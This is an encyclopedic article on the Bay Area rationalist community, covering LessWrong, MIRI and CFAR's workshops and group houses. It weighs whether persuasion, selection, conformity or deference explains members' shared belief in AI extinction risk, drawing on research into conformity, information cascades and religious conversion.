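# Workshops, group houses and social ties in the Bay Area rationalist community, and how they bore on belief in AI risk

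## The community, its organisations and its belief about AI

The rationalist community formed around the group blog LessWrong and essays on clear thinking by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught AI researcher. It has members in many countries, but since about 2010 its centre has been Berkeley and the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, where members have often shared houses, attended the same residential workshops and worked for the same few nonprofits. Many members believe that advanced AI may well cause human extinction unless people work to prevent it. Members, former members and outsiders disagree about whether some people adopted or kept this belief partly because their friends, homes and jobs were tied to it.

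### From a mailing list to LessWrong

In the community's history, AI came before rationality. In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Its first official purpose, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute increasingly worked on that problem.

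He found it hard to get other people to see it. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* describes him as annoyed that people on a mailing list he had set up around 2001 could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. He then withdrew to research AI safety, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the thinking skills that such research would need. In April 2003 he told the list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality.

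The book became a series of blog posts. From November 2006, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers of the blog Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong with his posts from that blog, and by April he had finished the long series called the Sequences. A year later he began a serial Harry Potter story with a rationalist theme. Several of MIRI's larger donors first heard of the institute through the story.

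LessWrong opened with a ban on discussing the institute and its AI project, which Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* lists among the topics still to be written up. Even so, the institute's review of 2009 openly called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", using the institute's old initials, and noted that many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had discovered the institute there. Many readers came for the essays on bias and had no interest in AI. But the essays' author had written them partly to prepare people for an argument about AI, so interest in rationality and belief in AI risk were never independent in this group. That overlap makes it harder to tell what the workshops and houses later added.

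### The belief, and the question of when

The argument for the belief is roughly as follows. Nothing suggests that human intelligence is the highest possible. If people build machines that surpass them at most mental work, including designing better machines, the machines could improve very fast. Such a machine would act on whatever goals its training or design had given it, and nobody yet knows how to make sure people can live with those goals. With enough ability and the wrong goals, it could destroy humanity without malice, simply because people were in the way.

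Members differ over how likely this is. Yudkowsky is near the pessimistic end. According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a biography on Kris Yotam's wiki, he has argued for a total halt to AI development and suggested that states should be ready to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, a longtime head of MIRI, published a book whose title is their conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others in the community think disaster is far less likely, but still likely enough to devote a career to the problem.

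"Timelines" are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most mental work. Two people who agree entirely about the danger can differ by thirty years about the date, and the date affects how they plan their lives. Someone who expects such machines in 2060 can finish a doctorate and raise children first, while someone who expects them in five years may feel that everything else has to wait. Ozy Brennan, a writer and member of the community, reports in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that many rationalists expect human-level AI very soon and that many also expect it to end in extinction without "heroic effort". Brennan writes that such beliefs can make it hard to see the point of being a nurse, a notary or a novelist.

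Whether the belief is true is a separate question from why particular people came to hold it. People can pick up a true belief from friends without checking it, or reach a false one after years of honest work. Evidence of social pressure in Berkeley would therefore not help predict what AI will do, and if the warnings proved correct, that would not show that everyone who repeated them had thought them through. Brennan criticises some groups within the community severely, which is compatible with her also crediting rationalists with being among the first to warn about AI.

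### CFAR, and why people moved to Berkeley

MIRI moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in February 2005. Anna Salamon began working on AI risk in 2008, when, by her estimate, about twenty people worldwide were doing perhaps five full-time jobs' worth of work on it. She recalls working very hard and feeling cut off from almost everyone else, for whom the danger "somehow couldn't register".

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was a response to people's difficulty in thinking clearly about AI risk. Yudkowsky had found that they often dismissed it, and in 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome the problem, according to a New York Times article quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The founders incorporated CFAR in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation. They made its present name public in May 2012 and legally adopted it that July, and 2012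 is usually given as the founding year. MIRI provided the original funding, and the two still shared a Berkeley office in 2016, according to a passage from the same newspaper in Isegoria's *The Happiness Code* (2016). In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a MIRI representative said that the institute had spent most of its history on community-building and rationality training, which CFAR and other groups had since taken over.

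In a fundraising post, *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025), Salamon writes that she worked on CFAR from 2012 to 2020 to provide a community in which people working on AI risk "could be less alienated from our surroundings". By her account, social life was part of the aim from the beginning. She also counts CFAR among the main creators of the Bay Area community, and recalls that some guests moved there after a workshop to work at MIRI.

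Other organisations had meanwhile moved to the area. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, finished its move from New York to San Francisco in February 2013, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, came in 2016 and left for Britain in 2019. LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area* collects members' reasons for moving there. One writer called the move one of the best things a person could do about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, because it offered jobs at like-minded organisations and the company of hundreds of like-minded people. Another thought that face-to-face discussion, at CFAR workshops for example, was far ahead of anything on the blogs. An advertisement for a three-bedroom house on Ward Street in Berkeley, at $4,100 a month, asked for tenants with close ties to the community so that as many members as possible could live near one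 another. CFAR also had reason to encourage moves, because its 2017 impact report found that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of a rise in a participant's "expected impact", CFAR's estimate of the good that person would do.

The same page includes some misgivings. One writer had watched enthusiastic people leave for Berkeley, go quiet on social media and seem like different people six months later. Another described the message of a winter gathering in the Bay Area as an admission that newcomers kept arriving for a community that did not really exist, only a few well-connected people whose time everyone wanted. These are impressions, and each could have an ordinary explanation, since people who make friends in a new city often post less and newcomers to expensive cities are often lonely. Still, the complaint about access to a small inner circle comes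 from the community's own members.

Group houses and meetings spread beyond California. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) mentions houses in New York and Boston and meetings in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. Berkeley was different because the employers, workshops and houses were all in one place.

### Chronology, 2010 to 2026

Brennan names Benton House as the first rationalist group house. In 2010 the Singularity Institute housed its Visiting Fellows on Benton Street in Santa Clara, and late that year it began moving them to Berkeley. A traveller who hoped to visit in January asked on LessWrong, in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, where the house had gone.

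The first week-long "minicamp", titled "Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk", ran from 28 May to 4 June 2011. A longer boot camp ran through that summer, and three more minicamps followed between May and July 2012. CFAR then held its main workshops regularly, with seven in 2013 and nine in 2014.

In December 2016 Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would focus on AI safety. In February 2018 CFAR and MIRI held their first AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop. They ran seven more that year and many in 2019. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described half his job as recruitment and outreach, and included the workshops in that half.

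The pandemic stopped all this, and in June 2020 CFAR announced a sabbatical. Salamon says she changed her mind that same year about what she had been doing. In autumn 2021 several former members, including the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor, published long accounts of their time in and around these organisations, and a large public argument followed.

CFAR's workshops did not stop altogether. Kingsley (2025), in *2022 Czech Workshops*, describes a series of four free workshops in Czechia in autumn 2022. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* presents the next event, held in California three years later, as the first mainline workshop since the Czech ones and the start of a trial. The second pilot took place near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, CFAR then announced a Bay Area workshop for 30 September to 4 October 2026. On 3 December Kingsley and pregreene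 (2026), in another post called *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, announced the following one for 23 to 27 March 2027.

Salamon had expected about four workshops in 2026, and these announcements cover two of them. The revived CFAR is small. All its instructors work very part-time, and at the end of 2025 it had about $129,000 in hand, enough for about four months. Nearly all the disputes concern CFAR before its revival, when it was larger.

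### How many people, and how good the evidence is

CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020, according to Salamon's restart announcement, *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*. Her fundraising post puts attendance at programmes of at least four and a half days at about 1,900. Together the figures imply some 32 people per event, which matches the typical workshop size CFAR used to give. Some people attended several times, so the number of individuals is lower than 1,900, but Salamon does not say by how much. In July 2017 CFAR claimed 909 workshop alumni on its home page. Most of these people never worked for MIRI or lived in a Berkeley group house, and the experiences of the few dozen at the centre may not be typical of the rest.

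Much of the evidence about both groups is testimony in LessWrong posts and comments, often written years after the events by people with friends or former employers on one side of the quarrel. People with a strong grievance or loyalty have more reason to write than people who enjoyed a workshop and went home. Interviews help a little. Brennan spoke to ten people associated with various groups on the edge of the community, and says that they included Brennan's exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. These ties got Brennan frank answers that an outside reporter might not have had, but they are also a reason for caution. Another is that Brennan was looking for groups that had gone wrong.

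A few surveys exist, including a study of people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. CFAR carried out both that study and the 2017 impact report, so it was measuring the success of its own work.

There is little written record of the workshops and in-person conversations that matter most here. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting on LessWrong, partly because the Bay Area community had grown and they could talk in person. A participant writes in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* that they were surprised by how little information existed online about what happens at one. Some of the silence was deliberate. Salamon writes that when people argued in public for CFAR to do things differently, she used to feel that she had to change course, refute them or prevent such criticism in future, for instance by withholding information about how CFAR worked. She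 describes this as a past failing and her post as an attempt to do better, but CFAR's statements from before 2020 still need to be read with that admission in mind.

Critics have also withheld details. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and long directed its curriculum, responded to the restart announcement by warning that he would not want anyone he loved in the care of some of the staff. He declined to give details because he did not want to tear the social fabric needlessly. Another commenter objected that an accusation without details can hang over an organisation for years, because readers cannot assess it and nobody can answer it. Salamon acknowledged Sabien's opposition in her fundraising post. She had her own complaints about the old workshops, mainly that staff had tried to do things "to" their guests, and she wrote that, as far as she could tell, the November 2025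 workshop did not have this problem.

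## Four ways a close group can come to share a belief

The claim that social ties in Berkeley propped up belief in AI risk contains four premises, and each of them invites its own objection.

1. Workshops, shared houses and jobs gave many members strong ties to one another. Universities, churches and start-ups do the same, though, and most people who attended a CFAR workshop never worked for MIRI or lived in a group house.
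2. Keeping those ties depended on holding the AI risk belief. A sceptic would want to see cases, since a community that prides itself on argument might well tolerate a dissenter who argued well, or even admire one.
3. Some people adjusted what they believed, or what they said, in order to keep the ties. This is a claim about motives, which other people cannot observe directly. Someone who changed their mind after moving to Berkeley may simply have heard better arguments there.
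4. As a result, members held the belief more firmly and more uniformly than the arguments alone would explain. But nobody has measured how much belief the arguments alone would produce. If they are good, near-agreement among people who have studied them is no surprise.

Someone can accept part of this and reject the rest. A community could agree more than the arguments warrant without anyone feeling pressure, for instance if doubters gradually left. And a few people could have adjusted their views to keep a room or a job without visibly changing opinion in the community as a whole.

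### Persuasion, selection, conformity and deference

Suppose a programmer moves to Berkeley with no view about AI, and three years later she tells people that it will probably cause human extinction. The ordinary explanation is persuasion, in which she heard arguments, checked them and found them good. Another possibility is deference, in which she adopted the belief because someone she trusts holds it, without checking the argument. A third is conformity, in which she states the belief, or has come to hold it, to keep her place in the group.

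Selection can lead a group to agree without changing anyone's mind, because people who already agree join and people who don't agree leave. In a group of programmers, for example, those still around after three years would mostly be the ones who found AI risk plausible to begin with.

The blog post *Changing Minds* (2026) ties conformity to group membership. It argues that a belief about a contested political or social question mainly signals which group a person belongs to, so changing the belief means leaving the group. People dispute whether belief in AI risk worked this way in Berkeley.

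The four explanations lead one to expect different things of the people involved.

| | Before joining | While a member | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Undecided or doubtful | Can give the argument and answer objections; says the same in private as in public | Keeps the belief until a better argument comes along |
| Selection | Already believed, or leaned that way | Belief hardly changes | Those who left had doubts before they went |
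| Conformity | Undecided or doubtful | Sounds more certain in public than in private | Changes their mind, or admits to old doubts, once the ties no longer matter |
| Deference | Undecided or doubtful | Sincere, but cannot reconstruct the argument; moves when the trusted person moves | Keeps the belief for as long as the trust lasts |

Real cases don't fit neatly into the table. Someone who repeats a view for years to please friends may come to believe it, leaving no gap between what they say and what they think. Persuasion depends on company too, because a person who lives with five believers hears the case for the belief at home but has to look for the case against it. A change of mind around the time someone leaves the group is also ambiguous. If doubts led the person to leave, that is selection. If the doubts surfaced only after the person had a new job and new friends, conformity is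 the more likely explanation. Telling the two apart requires knowing the order of events, which is often hard to establish years later.

### When doubters leave first

Selection can greatly change how common a belief is in a group, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a group has 70 believers and 30 doubters. Each year 5% of the believers and 20% of the doubters leave, and nobody joins.

| Year | Believers | Doubters | Share who believe |
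|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 70% |
| 1 | 66.5 | 24.0 | 73% |
| 2 | 63.2 | 19.2 | 77% |
| 3 | 60.0 | 15.4 | 80% |
| 4 | 57.0 | 12.3 | 82% |
| 5 | 54.2 | 9.8 | 85% |

The ratio of believers to doubters grows by a factor of about 1.19 (0.95 divided by 0.80) every year. After ten years, 93% of those left would believe. Newcomers slow the rise. If the group replaces everyone who leaves, and 70% of the recruits believe, the share of believers still reaches about 82% after five years and eventually settles near 90%.

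In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) proposed that some cults come out of a failed prophecy with stronger beliefs because their relatively sceptical members leave first, which shifts the group's average. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people who have given away their property cannot bear to admit a mistake, so each of them becomes more fanatical. Yudkowsky compared the departures to the way physicists cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape over an energy barrier. Each escaping atom takes more than its share of energy with it, so the remaining cloud gets colder.

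He also described how departures can change the minds of the people who stay, an effect the arithmetic leaves out. Once the moderates have gone, undecided members hear arguments from only one side, and the most committed have no one to hold them back. One of his examples is a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. A small left-wing group on the list insulted the libertarians until most of them left and most of the others stopped posting, and the list moved to the left.

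The examples in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* are anecdotes, and Yudkowsky offered no measurements of anyone's beliefs before and after a split. Departures do raise a group's average level of belief, but only when doubters leave faster than believers. The average rises whether doubters leave because the subject bores them or because other members make them unwelcome, but only the second reason would support the claim that people needed the belief to keep their ties.

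Strong ties can work against selection. Suppose the doubters in the example have homes, partners and jobs within the group, and so leave at the same rate as everyone else, 5% a year. The share of believers then stays at 70%. But the 30% who disagree now have a lot to lose, which gives them the most reason to keep quiet. Houses and jobs within a community may therefore reduce selection and increase conformity.

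### Copying people who may know better

Deference can produce agreement among people who are all behaving sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard account. In an informational cascade, the best choice for someone who has seen what others did is to copy them, whatever that person's own information suggests.

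In one example, a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and people announce their answers one after another. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Everyone hears the earlier announcements but not the clues behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first person has nothing but her own clue and announces what it suggests, so she is right 70% of the time. The second person announces the same answer if his clue agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses the coin. There are then three possible results:

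- Both announce the right answer, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595.
- Both announce the wrong answer, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195.
- They announce different answers, with probability 0.21.

If the first two people agree, the third should go along with them even when her own clue points the other way, because their agreement favours their answer by about three to one (0.595 to 0.195), while her clue favours the other by only seven to three. Her announcement therefore gives the fourth person no new information. He is in the same position as she was, so he does the same, as does everyone after him. If the first two disagree, the third person can work out that their clues cancelled, and the process starts again with her.

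A group like this eventually settles on one answer, and the chance that the answer is wrong is 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. That chance falls to about 16% if people follow their own clue when the evidence is balanced, instead of tossing a coin.

Copying is reasonable here, since someone who relied on their own clue alone would be wrong 30% of the time. But the group does far worse than it would by pooling its clues. If 101 people wrote down their clues in private and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. In the cascade, opinion has locked in by the sixth speaker in 99% of cases, so the agreement of a hundred people usually rests on the clues of the first two or four. An outsider who counted each person's agreement as separate evidence would greatly overestimate the evidence for the belief.

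Agreement of this kind is also fragile. Lecture notes on the 1992 model, Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, point out that a little new public information can make everyone switch, as with fashions for eating oat bran or drinking red wine. A community whose members defer to one another should therefore sometimes change its mind abruptly, such as when a respected person announces a new estimate. How far people at MIRI deferred to Yudkowsky about timelines was later disputed.

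Learning from other people can also work well. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the theory, lists efficient pooling of information among the possible outcomes, alongside wrong decisions and a complete halt to learning. Much depends on whether people pass on their reasons or only their conclusions. LessWrong's long posts and comment threads let people pass on their reasons. Conversation in person can do that too, but a newcomer who hears at a party that several clever people now expect human-level AI within ten years may hear only the conclusion.

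Even shared reasons can mislead people who count them more than once. *A potential problem with group epistemics*, an essay on a personal website, argues that people use one another's beliefs as evidence and forget that those beliefs partly rest on evidence they already have. Its example is an imagined Alice, who is trying to decide whether a claim about AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth) is true. Suppose she reads an essay about AI that justifies odds of three to one, or 75%. If she then treats the agreement of a friend who read the same essay as independent confirmation, she arrives at nine to one, or 90%. A second such friend takes her to 96%, though she has learned nothing new about AI.

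This kind of double counting could be one reason for group polarisation, the tendency of talk among like-minded people to push them further in the direction they already leaned. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) reports that researchers have observed this tendency in many settings. Group polarisation bears on the claim that Berkeley's members held their belief too firmly, because it can occur without any threat to anyone's friendships or job.

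### Saying what the others say

The classic evidence for conformity comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people to judge the length of lines. *The power of social influence* describes how Asch put each subject in a room with six people who were secretly working for him. These six answered aloud before the subject did, and on some questions they all gave the same wrong answer. On average, 35% of the subjects went along with the obviously wrong answer and 65% did not.

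Later results vary. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* summarises a 2019 replication by Ušto and colleagues, in which 59% of 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed at least once. Counting everyone who conformed even once gives a higher number than Asch's average, which is a different measure. The students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group than when it consisted of outsiders. If that holds more widely, friends and colleagues should have more influence than the strangers in Asch's experiment.

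*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* reports that Lalancette and Standing got mixed results when they replaced Asch's lines with something more ambiguous. It also cites Hock's objection that the set-up does not resemble real life. Both points matter for AI risk, because nobody can check the date of human-level AI by looking, as Asch's subjects could check the length of a line, and members of a community can argue back, ask for reasons and return to the subject later.

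The same paper distinguishes public compliance, where people say what the group says, from private acceptance, where they come to think it. Asch's result is usually read as compliance, with subjects giving wrong answers about the lengths of lines without coming to believe them. Group pressure may affect opinions differently. In an experiment on political attitudes by Levitan and Verhulst, people who had faced a unanimously opposed group changed their attitudes, and the change persisted afterwards. So if people in Berkeley did conform, they were not necessarily pretending. That makes conformity harder to detect, because people whose private views have changed will truthfully deny pretending.

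### Friends first, belief afterwards

Asch's subjects spent a short time with strangers. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965), a field study of a small religious group on the American West Coast, offers a closer parallel to a community of friends and housemates. The group's members expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. The group, to which Lofland and Stark gave a false name, was the early American branch of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church.

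They observed it from early 1962 to mid-1963, by which time they had counted 21 converts and obtained full information on 15. From these cases they drew seven conditions for complete conversion. Three described the person before the encounter with the group: lasting, acute frustration, a habit of seeing problems in religious terms, and a search for a new faith. The other four concerned the encounter itself. It had to come at a turning point in the person's life, the person had to form a bond with at least one member, ties to outsiders had to be weak or inactive, and the convert had to spend a lot of time with committed believers.

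People typically became attached to members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or strange. Lofland and Stark describe the last step as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". The first American convert brought in two women who lived near her, one of them brought in her husband, and he brought in a friend from work.

Many people agreed with the doctrine but did little about it while they lived elsewhere, so members worked hard to get them to move into the group's communal houses. One woman kept her own apartment through about 11 months of persuasion and pressure, then went from lukewarm belief to total dedication within two months of moving in.

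In another case, social ties drew someone away from the belief. A newly married student was drawn to the group, but his wife could not accept it. One evening he announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with the members, although he still thought their message was probably true. He lost the last of his belief only months later. His opinion followed his choice between two sets of ties, much as one would expect from conformity.

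Lofland and Stark warned that a model built on so few converts to one obscure doctrine might not apply elsewhere, and Lofland later revised it heavily. The comparison is still useful because later researchers tested the model's seven conditions on other groups and found the most support for the two that concern friendship and time together. It does not imply that MIRI or CFAR is a church.

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, examined Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members mostly lived in their own homes. Snow took part in it for a year and a half, and the two coded 504 testimonies from its newspaper. Someone they already knew had recruited 82% of the sample. Snow and Phillips found little support for most of the model's other conditions for conversion. Converts reported many earlier troubles, but so do most Americans in surveys. Converts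 did not need to have weak outside ties, and many got on better with family and colleagues after joining. Snow and Phillips suggested that a break with outsiders may matter more in groups that live communally or have a bad public reputation.

Four years later, Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies, including these two, in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (1984). Bonds with members were important in eight cases, intensive involvement with the group was important in all ten, and weak outside ties appeared in six. They also cited a study by Galanter of people who attended Unification Church workshops. Those who joined had fewer outside affiliations than those who went home.

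A friend may be the reason someone listens to an argument long enough to be persuaded, so none of this shows that friendship replaces argument. Joining a group also doesn't prove belief in its doctrine. Greil and Rudy complain that researchers often counted recruits as converts, although active members of a UFO group in one of the studies had lasting doubts about what its leaders taught. Snow and Machalek (1983) also object to treating membership as a sign of conversion. Likewise, working at an AI safety organisation or living in a group house in Berkeley is poor evidence of what someone thought about AI.

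Most of these studies also depend on what converts said afterwards, and converts tend to retell their earlier lives in the light of their new beliefs. McKinnon, who revisits Lofland and Stark's study, notes that people rewrite their life stories more or less continuously and that conversion only intensifies this. People who leave a community presumably do it too. Greil and Rudy advise trusting memories of events more than memories of motives and feelings. A former member's statement that they moved into a certain house in a certain month therefore deserves more weight than their statement that they felt pressure to agree. A loyal member's memory of having felt perfectly free calls for the same caution.

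### What makes people stay

In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter distinguished three kinds of commitment that hold a commune together once people have joined it. Continuance commitment means that staying is worth more to a member than leaving, cohesion commitment is attachment to the other members, and control commitment is acceptance of the group's norms. Each is built by one process that detaches people from their old life and another that attaches them to the new one. To build cohesion, for example, members give up outside relationships and take part in shared life and ritual.

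Her 1972 book compared 30 nineteenth-century American communes and counted those that lasted at least 25 years as successful. The successful ones generally demanded more of their members, who might have to share income, worship together or give up alcohol or sex. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examined records of 83 communes from the same century. According to *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019), the 2003 study found that the demands that most helped communes last were hard to fake, including uniform clothing and limits on contact with outsiders.

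Kanter's critics, whom Rubin and colleagues also summarise, object that her 25-year line is arbitrary, that she did not test whether communes that demanded more lasted longer across the whole range, and that she coded a commune as celibate even if it had practised celibacy for only part of its history. Newer communes may also work differently. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), analysed 454 modern American communes and found that survival between 1995 and 2000 depended on size, age and whether the commune owned its land. Religion, which had looked decisive in the older studies, had no significant direct effect once they controlled for factors like these.

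Rubin and colleagues surveyed living communities, got 215 usable responses, and found that how a community made decisions mattered most to whether people thought it was succeeding. Usually one person answered for the whole community, and the survey did not capture the views of people who had already left. Rubin and colleagues also cite Grinde and colleagues, who rank members of such communities among the happiest people anywhere, so close communal life is not harmful in itself.

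Kanter studied whether communes survive, and a commune can survive with members who no longer believe in its purpose but have nowhere else to go. Berkeley group houses might charge rent but did not normally take over their tenants' property, so the most relevant finding for them is probably one by Benjamin Zablocki, quoted by Bader and colleagues. He found that the best single predictor of whether someone would leave a commune was how many other members named them as a person they loved. The more who did, the less likely that person was to leave. Such affection gives people a reason to stay whatever they think of the doctrine. It puts pressure on them to believe only if they expect to lose it by disagreeing.

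### The community's own warnings

The rationalists knew much of this literature from the start. Yudkowsky's essay on evaporative cooling belongs to a series called "Death Spirals", about groups whose enthusiasm feeds on itself, and eleven days later he published another on the circle around Ayn Rand. Drawing on the cooling analogy, he advised groups to tolerate dissent and to wait until well after expulsion seems justified before expelling anyone. If a group removes its most extreme dissenters, he argued, the next, more moderate critic becomes the oddball.

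More than a hundred later posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister site, the Effective Altruism Forum, link to the essay. Some apply it to the community itself, including a December 2022 post titled *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now*. Salamon added her own term, "narrative syncing", for talk that looks like information but serves to get people to share one story.

Familiarity with these dangers could have protected members by giving doubters respectable words for what was bothering them. It could also have reassured members that people who knew so much about groupthink were unlikely to suffer from it. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* also argues for exclusion as well as tolerance. Yudkowsky cited the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's view that a science makes real progress only once its practitioners stop trying to stay accessible to outsiders, and he added that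 a technical mailing list may have to turn away even kindly people who lack the background. In April 2012 someone linked to the essay in a LessWrong discussion titled *Our Phyg Is Not Exclusive Enough* ("phyg" is "cult" in a simple letter cipher).

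## What a CFAR workshop was like and what it changed

### Four and a half days in one house

A standard (or "mainline") CFAR workshop runs from Wednesday evening to Sunday night or Monday morning. For those four and a half days, most participants live in one large house with the staff, usually in shared bedrooms. Participants take the same classes, practise in pairs, and talk over meals and into the evening. Salamon writes in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that she planned the 2025 pilots for about 25 participants, five instructors and a few volunteers. Earlier workshops were often larger, some with as many as 60 participants, according to Timelines.

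In the 2025 version, classes fill the first two days, and most of them come from the old workshops. Participants spend the second half combining the new skills and fitting them into their everyday lives. There are also nature walks, and a fire pit for anyone who would rather sit. Salamon advised some people not to come, including those who dislike constant company, are in the middle of a project they don't want to leave, have a history of mania or psychosis, or hate it when people who don't understand them try to tell them how to think.

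CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop from 2012 to 2020. For the 2025 pilots it charged $5,000 to people earning more than $170,000 a year, $2,000 to people who were under 25 or earned less than $75,000, and an amount in between to everyone else, with financial aid for a few. Adjusted for inflation, the top price was slightly lower than the old one, since $3,900 in 2012 is worth roughly $5,500 today. The fee covers room and board. Participants can ask for a refund if they decide two weeks after getting home that the workshop wasn't worth it.

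### Three techniques

Much of the teaching consists of short procedures that people try out on their own lives. A trigger-action plan, for example, turns an intention into a habit. Someone who keeps losing their keys chooses a moment that is bound to occur and easy to notice, such as closing the front door behind them, and attaches a small action to it, such as hanging the keys on a hook. Then they picture the two together several times, so that closing the door reminds them of the hook. If the plan fails after a few days, they look for a clearer trigger or an easier action. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) cites research in which these plans helped people less if they felt that others expected them to be perfect.

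In goal factoring, a person takes something they do or plan to do, lists every goal it serves and everything they dislike about it, and looks for a better way to reach each goal. As a check, they imagine reaching all those goals by other means. If they would still be reluctant to give the activity up, the list is missing something. Salamon applied the technique to her own workshop. She suggested that someone who wants a break and time to reflect could go camping with friends, someone who wants to support the rationality movement could start a local meetup, and someone who wants truer beliefs could write regular reviews of their progress, perhaps with a coach.

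The Hamming question is named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who asked colleagues at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. Workshop participants ask it about their own lives. They write down the problems that would change their lives most if solved, pick one, and ask what has stopped them from solving it. They then work on that problem in the other exercises, so a person might spend an afternoon goal factoring a failing marriage with someone they met the day before.

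These procedures themselves have nothing to do with AI. But a participant who has just asked what matters most, and isn't sure, may well look to the other people in the house for an answer. If several of the most impressive people there think AI could end humanity, AI risk will come up as an answer.

### What the company adds

Salamon gives two main reasons for this format. First, people usually need two days to get used to a particular group of strangers, so a workshop of four and a half days leaves two and a half for unusually earnest conversation. Second, she says "much of human thinking is social". She believes people let themselves think in a certain way when their conversation partners are willing to join in, and when they can see many others doing it who seem healthy and happy. She also hoped participants would make lasting friendships.

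If she is right, the format should work for almost any way of thinking. Someone whose friends change the subject whenever AI comes up might, in such a house, follow the argument to its end for the first time, among people who mostly accept its conclusion. Close bonds and a lot of time together were the two conditions best supported by research on religious conversion. The workshop provided both, but only briefly, and most participants then went home to people who had never heard of CFAR. Salamon suspects that the workshops did the most good for those who passed through quickly and kept other influences in their lives.

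CFAR's handbook is free, so people can learn the techniques without attending a workshop. Nobody seems to have compared people who only read it with people who attended, so opinions about whether the techniques or the company mattered more rest on impressions. One critic of the restart thought the main benefit had been networking. An alumnus of a free workshop in Prague in 2022 liked the event but found the techniques much like those of a time-management course combined with group coaching. He suspected that the mood of commitment, the participants' expectations, the way they were selected and the $5,000 fee accounted for some of the workshops' effect.

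The stories CFAR has collected from its alumni usually involve both its techniques and conversations with people they met through it. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) describes Benya Fallenstein, a doctoral student who had worked with MIRI but could not bring herself to leave her programme to join it, and found it hard to say why. Shortly after a workshop in July 2013, she talked it through with a CFAR staff member, partly by goal factoring. She worked out what bothered her, saw that she could fix it, and took the job. Jessica Taylor, who later became a critic, used her workshop in January 2015 to decide between Google and MIRI, through goal factoring and long conversations with participants and staff. She chose MIRI, and estimated a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined without CFAR.

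In other cases the people participants met seem to have mattered more. Stephanie Zolayvar was an engineer at Google in Seattle who gave part of her salary to charity. At CFAR events she got to know people who worked directly on the causes she donated to, and began to think of herself as someone who could do the same. She moved to the Bay Area in 2015, partly to be near the friends she had made. She credited CFAR's programmes with a third of her later progress and the rest of the local community with two thirds.

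Victoria Krakovna had given little thought to AI safety before she attended a forerunner of the CFAR workshops in 2011. When she moved to Boston that autumn, she looked up rationalists she had met at the event, and conversations in their circle helped persuade her to take the danger from AI more seriously. She later helped found the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, and joined DeepMind's safety team. Like many of the converts in the previous section, she made friends in the community before she came to share its concern, but the conversations she describes were about AI risk, so the arguments themselves may have persuaded her. CFAR picked all these people because they had gone on to do work it valued, so their stories show what could happen at a workshop but very little about what usually did.

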